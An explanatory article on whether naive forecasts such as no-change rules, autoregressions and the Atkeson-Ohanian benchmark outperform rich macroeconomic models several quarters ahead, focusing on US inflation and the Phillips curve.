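# Do simple forecasts beat rich economic models several quarters ahead?

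## The question, the benchmarks and how accuracy is measured

Macroeconomic forecasters predict quantities such as inflation, output growth, unemployment and interest rates, usually from one quarter to two or three years ahead. They can use a rich system, which is a set of equations linking many variables, with or without economic theory behind them. They can also use a simple rule based only on the variable's own past, such as "inflation next year will equal inflation last year". Economists have compared the two approaches systematically since the early 1970s. Beyond the first quarter or two, simple rules have often done as well as rich systems, and sometimes better, though the result depends on the variable, the period and the simple rule used.

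The question matters most to central banks. A change in interest rates takes a year or more to affect prices, so their decisions depend on forecasts several quarters ahead, where rich models have had the most trouble. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, describes forecasts as tools that help central banks set policy and manage market expectations. She also notes that often no single method consistently beats naive predictions over long evaluation periods.

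Diebold (1997), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, distinguishes unconditional forecasts of where the economy is likely to go from conditional forecasts of what would happen if, say, policymakers behaved in a particular way. Conditional forecasts need a structural model, so a rule based on last year's inflation cannot produce them. A model might therefore be worth keeping even if its forecasts were always less accurate than those of simple rules. Accuracy comparisons bear only on whether to trust the model's central projection for next year over a simple rule's.

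### The first comparisons

In the 1960s the rich models were large structural ones in the tradition of John Maynard Keynes. Economists estimated separate equations for variables such as consumption, investment, housing, prices and wages from past data, then solved them together. Federal Reserve staff built one, the FRB-MIT-Penn model, between 1966 and 1970 with academics led by Franco Modigliani of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Albert Ando of the University of Pennsylvania (Backhouse and Cherrier 2019, *The ordinary business of macroeconometric modelling*). The Fed wanted to produce forecasts for its policy committee and understand how its tools affected the economy. Modigliani and Ando mainly wanted to settle an argument with Milton Friedman over the role of money.

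Cooper (1972), in *The Predictive Performance of Quarterly Econometric Models of the United States*, re-estimated seven quarterly models on the same data for 1949 to 1960 and forecast the twenty quarters that followed. The FRB-MIT-Penn model was not among them. His benchmark was an autoregression, a regression of a variable on its own past values, using up to eight quarterly lags. He preferred it to simpler rules because it includes them as special cases. A forecast of no change is an autoregression with a weight of one on the latest value, and a forecast that the latest change will repeat is one with weights of two and minus one on the latest two values.

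The autoregressions were more accurate than the econometric models for about 30 per cent of the expenditure items in the national accounts, about 90 per cent of the income items, and nearly all of the price indexes and financial variables. In Cooper's summary of 33 selected series, the autoregression was the most accurate for 18 over the forecast period, although it was often compared with several other models at once. A structural model by Gary Fromm did best for real gross national product (GNP, the main output measure of the time).

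However, all of these forecasts were for one quarter ahead. Stephen Goldfeld, whose own model was one of the seven, made this his main objection in a published comment on Cooper. He argued that autoregressions can deteriorate badly at longer horizons, and gave average absolute errors for real GNP over 1955 to 1966 from a second-order autoregression and from the OBE model, also one of the seven.

| Quarters ahead | Autoregression, $ billion | OBE model, $ billion | OBE error divided by autoregression error |
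|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.60 | 2.35 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 6.93 | 3.58 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 9.55 | 4.47 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 11.39 | 4.92 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 13.17 | 5.42 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 14.43 | 5.82 | 0.40 |

Here the rich model's advantage widens with the horizon, the opposite of the pattern that later became familiar. Part of that probably comes from the set-up. The structural models took government spending and some other items as given, and a simulation of past years can use their actual values, which a forecaster at the time would have had to guess. Such choices can change measured accuracy substantially. When Goldfeld dropped two equations from a version of the FRB-MIT model and used actual values in their place, its mean squared error for real GNP one quarter ahead fell from 12.2 to 9.9 over 1958 to 1968, but rose from 9.6 to 12.4 over 1963 to 1968.

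He also doubted that Cooper's re-estimated models were still the same as the originals. For example, Cooper had turned a semiannual model in first differences into a quarterly one in levels, and had put Goldfeld's own spending equations into current dollars when the originals were in real terms. Some of the errors look too large to reflect economics alone. For personal income, the mean squared error was 1.3 for the autoregression, 6.8 for the best structural model and 718 for the OBE model. It is therefore hard to treat the study as clear evidence against structural modelling.

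In the same year, Nelson (1972) compared the Federal Reserve's own model with univariate equations in *The Prediction Performance of the FRB-MIT-PENN Model of the U.S. Economy*. Diebold calls the article a classic among several studies of the early 1970s in which simple statistical extrapolations, with no assumptions about economic structure, often forecast economic activity as well as the large models did. He counts those studies among the causes of the Keynesian models' decline, along with that decade's combination of high inflation and high unemployment and growing doubts about the theory behind them.

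Forecasts that people actually published did better against simple benchmarks. Zarnowitz (1992), in *The Record and Improvability of Economic Forecasting*, compared year-ahead US forecasts for 1953 to 1984, from surveys, presidential advisers and two econometric services, with simple extrapolations. The extrapolation was the average of the previous four years for output growth and the previous year's rate for inflation. The forecasters were more accurate in every period, except on inflation in 1959 to 1967, when their average absolute error was 0.6 percentage points against 0.3 for the extrapolation. In 1977 to 1984 their error was 1.0 against 3.2 for real GNP growth and 1.1 against 1.3 for inflation. It is hard to tell from the error ratios alone how much of the forecasters' advantage on output came from their skill and how much from a poor benchmark.

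### The simple forecasts

Write y(t) for the value of a variable in quarter t, and f(t,h) for the forecast of y(t+h) that uses data up to quarter t. The number h is the forecast horizon. The simple forecasts are then:

- No-change forecast, or random walk: f(t,h) = y(t) at every horizon.
- Mean forecast: f(t,h) = [y(1) + y(2) + … + y(t)] / t at every horizon.
- Autoregression of order p, or AR(p): f(t,1) = c + a₁y(t) + a₂y(t−1) + … + aₚy(t−p+1), where the forecaster estimates c and the a's from past data.
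- Atkeson-Ohanian forecast, after the economists Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian: with π₄(t) for inflation over the four quarters up to t, the forecast of π₄(t+4) is π₄(t).

The term "no-change forecast" can mean different things. A no-change forecast for the level of GDP implies zero growth, while one for the growth rate implies that the latest quarter's growth will continue indefinitely. For inflation, the no-change forecast on quarterly data carries forward one quarter's rate. The Atkeson-Ohanian forecast carries forward the average of four, so a single unusual quarter affects it much less. Zarnowitz's inflation benchmark applied this same rule to calendar years.

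Studies also count horizons differently. Official figures for a quarter appear only after it has ended, so a forecaster in May has data up to the first quarter and must still estimate the second. Economists call this estimate a nowcast. Some studies label the current quarter horizon 0 and others horizon 1, so the same forecast can be "four quarters ahead" in one study and "five quarters ahead" in another.

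### The rich systems

A Phillips curve forecast predicts inflation from unemployment or another measure of economic slack, meaning unused capacity. The reasoning is that a tight labour market pushes up wages and then prices, so low unemployment now points to higher inflation later.

A vector autoregression (VAR) regresses each of several variables on past values of all of them, with little theory about what causes what. With seven variables and four quarterly lags, each equation has 29 coefficients and the whole system has 203, which is a lot to estimate from a few decades of quarterly data. A Bayesian VAR is the same system with the coefficients pulled toward a simple prior, often the no-change forecast for each variable, to keep a large system from fitting noise.

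A factor model condenses many series, often more than a hundred, into a few common components and uses them to forecast. The idea is that a few shared shocks drive much of the movement in all the series.

A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model is an estimated structural model that derives the behaviour of households, firms and the central bank from assumptions about preferences, technology and expectations. Economists adopted this approach partly because the equations of older Keynesian models could shift when policy changed.

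The Greenbook, called the Tealbook since 2010, is the Federal Reserve staff's forecast for the committee that sets US monetary policy. Staff economists make it by judgement, drawing on several models and a great deal of current data.

A time-series foundation model is a neural network pretrained on a very large number of series from many fields. It can forecast a new series from its recent values without being trained on that series.

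### Direct and iterated forecasts

An equation for next quarter has to reach a year or two ahead somehow, and there are two routes. Take an AR(1) with a mean of zero. In the iterated method the forecaster estimates the one-quarter equation, gets a coefficient a, and feeds each forecast back in as if it were data:

f(t,1) = a·y(t), f(t,2) = a·f(t,1) = a²·y(t), and in general f(t,h) = aʰ·y(t).

In the direct method, the forecaster regresses y(t+h) on y(t) separately for each horizon h and uses the resulting coefficient, b(h), to compute the forecast f(t,h) = b(h)·y(t).

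If the one-quarter equation is right, aʰ and b(h) converge to the same value as the data grow, and the iterated forecast has less estimation error. If the equation is wrong, iteration compounds the mistake. Suppose a series has variance 1, half from a persistent component that follows an AR(1) with coefficient 0.9 and half from noise that lasts one quarter. The correlation is 0.45 between neighbouring quarters and 0.33 between quarters a year apart. A one-quarter AR(1) has a coefficient of 0.45, and iterating it four times gives 0.04, so the forecast is close to the mean. The direct four-quarter equation has a coefficient of 0.33. Ignoring estimation error, the mean squared error is 0.97 for the iterated forecast and 0.89 for the direct one. Adding lags to the one-quarter equation would remove much of the difference.

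McCracken and McGillicuddy (2017), in *An Empirical Investigation of Direct and Iterated Multistep Conditional Forecasts*, test how often this matters in practice. They drew 2,000 random pairs of monthly US series from FRED-MD, a standard dataset of more than a hundred macroeconomic series, and forecast 3 to 24 months ahead by both methods. For 1979 to 2002, the iterated forecasts were typically a little better, except for prices, wages and money, where direct forecasts were often better if the equations had few lags. They then forecast 2003 to 2016 with equations estimated on data from 1984 onward, around the start of the Great Moderation, a period of low US macroeconomic volatility. The two methods were about equally accurate for real and financial series, but the direct method was clearly better for prices, wages and money, and its advantage grew with the forecast horizon. Most of their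 tests concern conditional forecasts, in which the future path of one variable is an input, but the results shifted in the same way for ordinary unconditional forecasts.

An iterated AR(1) forecast of inflation is much easier to beat than a direct autoregression with several lags. A study that reports beating "an AR" without giving its specification therefore omits a detail that could decide the result.

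### Data vintages and measures of error

Statistical agencies revise GDP and many other series for years after first publishing them. Real-time data are the figures as they stood on the forecast date, and economists call each such snapshot a vintage. The economists Faust and Wright point out that many papers reporting gains from forecasting with large numbers of predictors used revised data, which no forecaster could have had at the time. Revised data can also favor simple forecasts. Fildes and Stekler (1999), in *The State of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, note that evaluators who compare published forecasts with a time-series benchmark usually estimate the benchmark on the latest data, which gives it an advantage the original forecasters lacked.

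A second choice is which figures count as the outcome. The analyst Stephen McNees scored forecasts against the latest available data, on the view that a forecaster should predict what really happened. Zarnowitz used the figures published 45 days after the quarter's end, because nobody can reasonably predict how an agency will later revise its methods. Fildes and Stekler tabulate McNees's evaluations of forecasts of real GNP growth for 1971 to 1976. The mean absolute error was 1.86 percentage points against the figures available in 1976, but a sixth lower, at 1.55, when the same forecasts were scored against those available in 1985. Coroneo adds that revisions are a serious problem for GDP growth and much less of one for inflation.

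The most common measure of accuracy is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared forecast error. An RMSE means little on its own, because inflation is far easier to forecast in some decades than in others. The relative RMSE is a model's RMSE divided by the benchmark's over the same quarters. A value of 0.90 means that the model's RMSE is 10 per cent smaller, and any value above 1 means that the benchmark was more accurate.

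The predictive R² compares a forecast with the variability of the thing itself:

predictive R² = 1 − (mean squared forecast error) / (variance of the variable).

A perfect forecast scores 1. The mean forecast, which predicts the historical average, scores 0 more or less by construction, and less accurate forecasts score below 0. A forecast's informative horizon is the longest horizon at which it is still more accurate than the mean forecast.

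A relative RMSE of 0.95 could be due to chance, and the usual check is the Diebold-Mariano test. For each date t, d(t) is the first forecast's loss (normally its squared error) minus the second's. The test statistic is the average of d(t) divided by the standard error of that average. If the two forecasts are equally accurate, the statistic follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so a value beyond about ±1.96 rejects equal accuracy at the 5 per cent level.

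The standard error needs adjusting at longer horizons because the forecasts overlap. Two eight-quarter-ahead forecasts issued in successive quarters share seven quarters of surprises, so their errors are correlated. McCracken and McGillicuddy, for instance, use a standard error that allows for correlation over one and a half times the horizon. Even with such a correction, ten years of quarterly forecasts at an eight-quarter horizon contain only five that do not overlap, and Coroneo warns that forecast tests can mislead in samples this small. Many real differences in accuracy several quarters ahead will therefore not be statistically significant, and failing to reject equal accuracy is weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

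### A worked example

It is easiest to see how good or bad a simple forecast can be when the best possible forecast is known. Suppose y has mean zero and variance 1 and follows an AR(1) with coefficient φ, so that y(t+1) = φ·y(t) plus a random shock. After h quarters, the influence of today's value has shrunk to φʰ, and the rest of y(t+h) comes from shocks that nobody could have foreseen.

The best forecast is φʰ·y(t). It accounts for φ²ʰ of the variance, so its mean squared error is the remainder, 1 − φ²ʰ. The no-change forecast has an error of y(t+h) − y(t). Each term has variance 1 and their covariance is φʰ, so the mean squared error is 2(1 − φʰ). The mean forecast is always zero, so its mean squared error is 1 at every horizon.

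| φ | Quarters ahead | Best forecast | No change | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 0.81 | 1.14 | 1 |
| 0.35 | 1 | 0.88 | 1.30 | 1 |
| 0.35 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.97 | 1 |

Predictability falls as the horizon lengthens, however skilled the modeller. Even for the persistent series, the best forecast from its own past has a predictive R² of 0.81 one quarter ahead, 0.43 at four quarters and 0.19 at eight. A forecaster would need to know the process exactly to achieve this, and one who has to estimate the coefficients would do worse. A rich system can do better only if other variables carry information about y(t+h) that y(t) does not, and if the data are good enough to estimate that relationship reliably. For the series with φ = 0.35, past values have essentially no predictive value after a year.

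How hard the "naive" no-change forecast is to beat depends on the horizon and on how persistent the series is. For the persistent series, its RMSE one quarter ahead is within 3 per cent of the best possible, so any model's improvement on it would be hard to see. Eight quarters ahead, it is less accurate than forecasting the mean. In general, the no-change forecast beats the mean only while φʰ is above one half, which holds up to six quarters ahead for φ = 0.9 and never for φ = 0.35.

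Interest rates and unemployment behave more like the first series, and quarterly GDP growth more like the second. A new model of GDP growth with a relative RMSE of 0.71 at four quarters would be a 29 per cent improvement on the no-change forecast, but the mean forecast in the table's last row has the same relative RMSE and a predictive R² of zero.

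## US inflation after 1984: the Phillips curve against last year's inflation

The simple benchmark for forecasting US inflation is the Atkeson-Ohanian forecast, which carries the past year's inflation forward. Forecasts based on unemployment were usually more accurate than this benchmark before 1984, but they rarely have been since, and some have been much worse. This seems to be largely because of how inflation itself behaves, apart from any change in its link with unemployment.

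### The forecasting equation

The economist A. W. Phillips reported in 1958 that British wages rose faster in years of low unemployment between 1861 and 1957. US prices followed a similar pattern in the 1960s, and policymakers began to predict inflation from current unemployment. The relationship broke down in the 1970s, when inflation and unemployment were both high. Milton Friedman, Edmund Phelps and others had objected to it on the grounds that workers and employers care about wages after inflation, so they build the inflation they expect into the wages they agree on.

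Forecasters therefore moved to a version in which unemployment predicts the change in inflation:

π₄(t+4) − π₄(t) = b·[u(t) − u*] + error

Here u(t) is the unemployment rate, b is negative, and π₄(t) is four-quarter inflation as before. The constant u* is the unemployment rate at which inflation stays steady, called the non-accelerating inflation rate of unemployment (NAIRU). The forecaster regresses past changes in inflation on unemployment, with intercept a and slope b, and computes u* as −a/b.

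If b is zero, this equation becomes the Atkeson-Ohanian forecast. A Phillips curve with the correct values of b and u* would therefore be at least as accurate on average. If an estimated Phillips curve does worse over many years, the values estimated from earlier data were probably wrong for those years.

Most forecasting studies use a longer version, which they estimate by the direct method for each horizon h:

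average inflation over the next h quarters − π(t) = a + b·u(t) + terms in recent changes in inflation + terms in recent changes in unemployment + error

where π(t) is the latest quarter's inflation at an annual rate. Economists often replace unemployment with another measure of slack, such as the output gap (how far GDP is above or below its sustainable level) or the share of industrial capacity in use.

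### Atkeson and Ohanian's test

In *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, Atkeson and Ohanian (2001) compared three sets of forecasts for 1984 to 1999 with the naive forecast that is now named after them. The first set came from the textbook Phillips curve. The second came from two longer equations like those the economists James Stock and Mark Watson had used, one with unemployment and the other with an index of 85 indicators of economic activity. The third came from the Federal Reserve's staff. None was more accurate than the naive forecast.

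The textbook equation did worst. In *The Magic's Gone*, an account of the study for the Minneapolis Fed, Clement (2001) reports that the naive forecast was 88 per cent more accurate, presumably meaning that the textbook equation's RMSE was 1.88 times as large. The naive forecast was at least 4 per cent better than the activity-index equation and about as good as the longer unemployment equation. The staff forecasts, public only up to 1996, had errors 1.01 times as large as the naive forecast's.

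Stock and Watson (2008), in *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*, count 264 specifications in the study, covering three price indexes, two measures of activity and many choices of lags. The RMSE ranged from 0.99 to 1.94 times that of the naive forecast, so the best Phillips curve reduced the error by 1 per cent and the worst nearly doubled it.

Atkeson and Ohanian also found that the Phillips curve forecasts were no better than a coin flip at predicting whether inflation would rise or fall. This is a separate failing from a large RMSE. The naive forecast always predicts no change, so a central bank might reasonably keep a less accurate model if it reliably warned of a rise or fall.

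The textbook equation failed because its slope had changed. Clement reports that the line fitted to data for 1960 to 1983 implied a NAIRU of about 6 per cent. With unemployment at 4 per cent, that line implied that inflation would rise by about 1 percentage point over the next year, while the line for 1984 to 1999 implied a rise of only a quarter of a point. Unemployment fell a long way in the late 1990s, so a forecaster using the older data would have repeatedly predicted a rise in inflation that did not come. The San Francisco Fed (2002) listed three possible reasons for such instability: a change in monetary policy that altered people's expectations, demographic shifts that moved the NAIRU, and productivity changes that affected how much wage growth fed into prices.

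Atkeson and Ohanian concluded that economists should abandon the search for better Phillips curve models for forecasting inflation. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, which covers one country during a single period of low and stable inflation.

### Earlier results and replies

Phillips curves had a good forecasting record up to 1984. Stock and Watson's survey cites a 1987 study by David Stockton and James Glassman of an equation that used past inflation, a measure of slack such as unemployment, and supply shocks such as food and energy prices. Over 1977 to 1984, the equation's root mean squared error eight quarters ahead was 20% lower than that of a fourth-order autoregression.

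In 1999 Stock and Watson tested 168 indicators as predictors of US consumer price inflation one year ahead. The root mean squared error of the unemployment equation was 0.89 times that of an autoregression in 1970 to 1983, but 1.01 times in 1984 to 1996. An index built from many activity indicators beat the autoregression in both periods. In 2001 Atkeson and Ohanian found that a similar index was less accurate than the naive forecast that inflation would match last year's.

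These two results are compatible because Atkeson and Ohanian's benchmark was considerably more accurate than an autoregression in those years, so a model could beat the autoregression but lose to their benchmark. Their main contribution was arguably to find a better simple forecast, since several economists had already noticed during the 1990s that Phillips curves were losing their advantage.

Other economists then found that the result held for the period as a whole, but often not for parts of it or for every price index. According to the survey, Fisher, Liu and Zhou found in 2002 that Phillips curves beat the naive forecast in 1977 to 1984, and again in 1993 to 2000 when forecasting the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE). They also found that equations using the activity index correctly predicted the direction of inflation 60 to 70 per cent of the time.

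The best forecast also depends on the horizon. Diron and Mojon looked at core PCE inflation, which leaves out food and energy, from 1995 to 2007. The naive forecast was best four quarters ahead, but at eight quarters a constant forecast of 2 per cent beat both the naive forecast and an autoregression. They chose 2 per cent with hindsight, though, and a forecaster in 1995 might not have picked it.

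Clark and McCracken argued that much of the Phillips curve's poor record could be chance. The years 1990 to 2003 contain only 14 non-overlapping four-quarter periods, so a ratio of error variances from those years is very imprecise. Their simulations suggested that a stable Phillips curve could have produced much of the apparent deterioration, though they also found signs that the coefficient on the output gap had changed.

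### Easier and harder to forecast

Stock and Watson (2006), in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, compared the same forecasts before and after 1984, using the price index for GDP. The target is average inflation over the next one, two, four or eight quarters, starting with the first quarter after the latest data. Each forecast uses an equation estimated only on earlier quarters, but the data are as published in 2005, so this is not a real-time test. The table gives the RMSE of an autoregression in percentage points, then the RMSE of the other two forecasts relative to it. These ratios are the square roots of the relative mean squared errors that Stock and Watson report.

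| Forecast period | Quarters ahead | Autoregression, RMSE | Atkeson-Ohanian, relative RMSE | Phillips curve with unemployment, relative RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1983 | 1 | 1.72 | 1.40 | 0.92 |
| 1970–1983 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 0.96 |
| 1970–1983 | 4 | 1.89 | 1.03 | 0.94 |
| 1970–1983 | 8 | 2.38 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 1984–2004 | 1 | 0.78 | 1.10 | 0.97 |
| 1984–2004 | 2 | 0.68 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 1984–2004 | 4 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 1.22 |
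| 1984–2004 | 8 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 1.33 |

Inflation forecasts became more accurate in the second period, but knowing about unemployment no longer gave forecasters an advantage. Four quarters ahead, the autoregression's RMSE fell by two-thirds, and the Phillips curve's fell from about 1.8 points to 0.75. At that horizon, the Phillips curve's RMSE was 9 per cent below the naive forecast's in the first period and 29 per cent above it in the second.

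The naive forecast was also poor before 1984. After 1984, it was less accurate than an autoregression one or two quarters ahead but more accurate four and eight quarters ahead. Atkeson and Ohanian tested only the four-quarter horizon.

### Trend and noise

To explain these changes, Stock and Watson use a very small model with no economic variables in it. Inflation in each quarter is the sum of a trend and some noise:

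π(t) = τ(t) + η(t)

τ(t) = τ(t−1) + ε(t)

The noise η(t) lasts one quarter, as when a storm briefly raises petrol prices. The trend τ(t) is a random walk, so a shock ε(t) to it is permanent. Nobody observes the two parts separately.

Future noise and future trend shocks both average zero, so the current estimate of the trend is the best forecast for both next quarter and two years ahead. The forecaster only has to judge how much of the latest inflation figure to attribute to the trend, which depends on how large the two kinds of shock usually are.

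We measure variances in units of the noise variance, so the noise has variance 1 and trend shocks have variance q.

1. After the latest figure, suppose the forecaster's estimate of the trend has an error variance of P. By next quarter the trend has moved, so the error variance of the old estimate is P + q.
2. The new inflation figure also measures the trend, with an error variance of 1. The best average of the two puts a weight of w = (P + q)/(P + q + 1) on the new figure.
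3. The error variance of that average is also (P + q)/(P + q + 1), so the new P equals w.
4. Once the process settles down, P stays the same from quarter to quarter. Replacing P with w gives w² + qw − q = 0, so w = [√(q² + 4q) − q]/2.

If trend and noise shocks have equal variance, q = 1 and w = 0.62. If the variance of trend shocks is a tenth that of noise shocks, q = 0.1 and w = 0.27. The rest of the weight goes to the previous estimate, which is an average of older figures, so the weights decline geometrically with age.

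If inflation has been steady at 2 per cent and then rises to 4 per cent in the newest quarter, the forecast for every future quarter rises to 3.2 per cent with w = 0.62 and to 2.5 per cent with w = 0.27. The no-change forecast on quarterly data rises to 4 per cent, while the Atkeson-Ohanian forecast rises to 2.5 per cent, almost the same as with w = 0.27.

Stock and Watson estimated the standard deviation of trend shocks at 0.91 percentage points for 1960 to 1983 and 0.26 for 1984 to 2004. The standard deviation of the noise hardly changed, going from 0.66 to 0.61. The next table gives the weights these estimates imply, along with the two round-number cases. Columns may not add to 1 because of rounding.

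| Quarter of inflation data | q = 1 | q = 0.1 | Estimate, 1960–1983 | Estimate, 1984–2004 | Atkeson-Ohanian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| One earlier | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Two earlier | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Three earlier | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| All older quarters | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0 |

The Atkeson-Ohanian weights are quite close to the best ones for 1984 to 2004 but far from the best ones for the earlier period, when forecasters needed to react quickly to new data. On this account, the naive forecast succeeded because a four-quarter average happened to suit inflation in the later period.

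The model explains less well why the naive forecast was weak one or two quarters ahead after 1984. The naive forecast and the trend estimate each give one number for all horizons, so the similarity of their weights should help at short horizons too. Chance may account for some of the weakness, since the naive forecast's relative mean squared error at one quarter was 1.22, with a standard error of 0.29.

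The same model shows why errors fell. The mean squared error of a four-quarter forecast has three parts: uncertainty about today's trend, the noise in the next four quarters (which largely averages out), and the trend shocks still to come. A trend shock in the first quarter affects inflation in all four, while one in the last affects only that quarter, so the shocks have weights of 1, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 in the four-quarter average. Together they contribute 1 + (3/4)² + (1/2)² + (1/4)² = 1.875 times the variance of a trend shock.

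| Source of four-quarter forecast error | 1960–1983 | 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the current trend | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Future trend shocks | 1.57 | 0.13 |
| Future noise | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Total mean squared error | 1.99 | 0.35 |

Almost all of the improvement came from smaller trend shocks, and trend shocks are also what a variable like unemployment would most plausibly help to predict. If unemployment had predicted a third of the variance of future trend shocks in both periods, it would have cut the RMSE by about 14 per cent in the first period but only 6 per cent in the second. An estimated equation would do worse, because it would add errors of its own.

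### Why the Phillips curve fell behind

Stock and Watson give two further reasons why Phillips curves did badly after 1984. First, the longer equation is an autoregression with unemployment added, so it shares the autoregression's faults. When trend shocks are small, the best forecast puts a good deal of weight on old data. An autoregression then needs many lags, and the forecaster has to estimate all their coefficients. Second, unemployment moved less in the Great Moderation, so it explained less of inflation even if its effect was unchanged.

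It is unclear whether slack's effect on inflation shrank after 1984. Stock and Watson measured slack by the unemployment gap, the difference between unemployment and its own slow-moving average. In the standard equation, its coefficient shrank from −0.37 before 1984 to −0.10 afterwards. When they restricted the inflation lags to decline as the trend-and-noise model implies, it shrank from −0.33 to −0.14. These changes are big, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a constant coefficient.

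The gap also looks more useful in hindsight than it would have been at the time. It was a statistically significant predictor of inflation after 1984 when Stock and Watson computed the average using both earlier and later data. It was not significant when they used only the data up to each quarter, which is all a forecaster would have had.

Stock and Watson then let both variances drift over time, so that the weight on new data can change from quarter to quarter. The implied weight on the newest quarter was above 0.75 in the 1970s and about 0.15 by 2004. Four quarters ahead, the model's RMSE relative to the autoregression was 0.91 in 1970 to 1983 and 0.95 in 1984 to 2004. The naive forecast's ratios were 1.03 and 0.94. Unlike the naive forecast and the Phillips curve, the drifting model did well in both periods. However, Stock and Watson used the full dataset to choose the setting that controls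 how fast the variances drift, so these results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy.

After 1984 the naive forecast was more accurate than the drifting model for the other price indexes. Four quarters ahead, its RMSE relative to an autoregression was 0.84 for core PCE, 0.86 for all PCE and 0.88 for the consumer price index (CPI), compared with 0.88, 0.93 and 1.03 for the drifting model. Stock and Watson still considered it imprudent to adopt a rule with fixed weights, either as a benchmark or for real forecasts, because the behaviour of inflation had changed before and could change again. It did change again in 2021.

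They also evaluated a trend-and-noise equation for monthly CPI inflation, published in 1977 by G. William Schwert and Charles Nelson, who had earlier tested the Federal Reserve's model. The equation was estimated on data for 1953 to 1971. It forecast badly in the late 1970s, but after 1984 it gave the best forecast in 11 of the 16 combinations of price index and horizon, because the variance of trend shocks had returned to roughly its 1953–71 level.

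### When unemployment did help

Two years later, Stock and Watson published a survey in which they tested 192 forecasting procedures on five price indexes, using data from 1953 to early 2008. Their benchmark was the trend-and-noise model with drifting variances. These are some of their results for CPI inflation four quarters ahead, again on revised data.

| Forecast period | Benchmark RMSE, points | Autoregression, relative RMSE | Atkeson-Ohanian, relative RMSE | Phillips curve with unemployment, relative RMSE |
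|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–1976 | 1.99 | 1.09 | 1.23 | 0.96 |
| 1977–1984 | 2.35 | 1.05 | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| 1985–1992 | 1.39 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 1993–2000 | 0.68 | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.28 |
| 2001–2007 | 1.05 | 1.39 | 1.14 | 1.36 |

The Phillips curve was slightly more accurate than the benchmark until 1992 and much less accurate afterwards. How accurate it looks depends heavily on which forecast it is compared with. From 1985 to 1992, its RMSE was 2 per cent below the benchmark's and about 12 per cent below the autoregression's. From 2001 to 2007, it was slightly more accurate than the autoregression, but its errors were 36 per cent larger than the benchmark's.

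Stock and Watson found that Phillips curves forecast relatively well in the early 1980s, the early 1990s and around 1999, and relatively badly around 1985 and in the mid-1990s. Different measures of economic activity tended to succeed and fail at the same times, so the choice of measure mattered less than whether to use one at all.

When unemployment was more than about 1.5 percentage points above or below its slow-moving average, Phillips curves improved substantially on the benchmark. When the gap was small, they did worse. This makes sense, because a small gap carries little information about future inflation, but the forecaster still has to estimate its coefficient, which adds error.

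Stock and Watson asked whether a forecaster who learned that unemployment was about to jump by two points would lower their inflation forecast. The average results suggest ignoring the news, but Stock and Watson suspected that most practical forecasters would lower their forecasts. The evidence that unemployment helps predict inflation when the unemployment gap is large is preliminary, because the pattern was clearest for gaps computed with later data. A forecaster who has to judge in real time whether the gap is large would find the pattern harder to exploit.

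Kishor and Koenig offer some more support for slack as a predictor of inflation. They used surveys and several inflation series to separate inflation's long-term trend and cyclical part from short-lived noise, then forecast PCE inflation in real time. Forecasts improved when they estimated their equations on inflation with the noise removed, and improved again when they added a measure of slack based on unemployment. The gains were statistically significant against both autoregressions and professional forecasters. The gain over professional forecasters is more impressive, because autoregressions are a fairly weak benchmark in this period.

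### Surveys and the glide path

Rich models that used other variables did not beat simple forecasts either. *Do Macro Variables, Asset Markets or Surveys Forecast Inflation Better?* (Ang, Bekaert and Wei, 2005) compared univariate models, Phillips curves, models based on interest rates at different maturities, and surveys. It tested their forecasts of inflation over the coming year from the end of 1985 to the end of 2002, and separately from the end of 1995. The benchmark was an ARMA(1,1), a first-order autoregression that also uses the latest forecast error.

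Phillips curves had a lower RMSE than the benchmark in only 9 of 80 comparisons, and interest-rate models in 10 of 120. Surveys did much better. For CPI inflation after 1985, the median forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters had an RMSE 0.78 times the benchmark's. After 1995, the ratio was 0.86 for both that survey and the median household forecast in the University of Michigan's consumer survey. Adjusting the survey forecasts for their past biases generally made them worse.

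If anything, these comparisons were unfair to the surveys, because Ang and colleagues gave the Phillips curves revised data. For PCE inflation, though, the benchmark was almost always more accurate than the surveys. This is unsurprising, since the survey respondents were asked about CPI inflation. A no-change forecast of annual inflation did particularly well on PCE inflation but did not beat the surveys on any of the three versions of the CPI.

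The surveys' advantage is also fairly recent. Only the Livingston survey of economists goes back far enough to compare periods. Its RMSE relative to a simple equation was 1.05 in 1960 to 1985 and 0.79 in 1986 to 2002, so professional forecasters were slightly worse than the equation in the decades that included the great rise in inflation and considerably better once inflation had settled down. Ang and colleagues suggest that professionals may recognise a structural change sooner than a regression does. The Livingston figures fit this view poorly, because the survey did worse in the earlier period, when the largest changes in inflation occurred.

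Faust and Wright (2013), in *Forecasting Inflation*, later compared a large set of methods and again found that surveys based on judgement beat models, often by a wide margin. A very simple rule did about as well as the surveys. It draws a smooth path from a survey's estimate of inflation in the current quarter to its long-run forecast.

For example, suppose the survey estimates are 4 per cent for current inflation and 2 per cent for long-run inflation, and the gap between them halves each quarter. The forecasts for the next four quarters are 3.0, 2.5, 2.25 and 2.1 per cent. The forecaster does not need unemployment data or an estimate of how inflation relates to any other variable.

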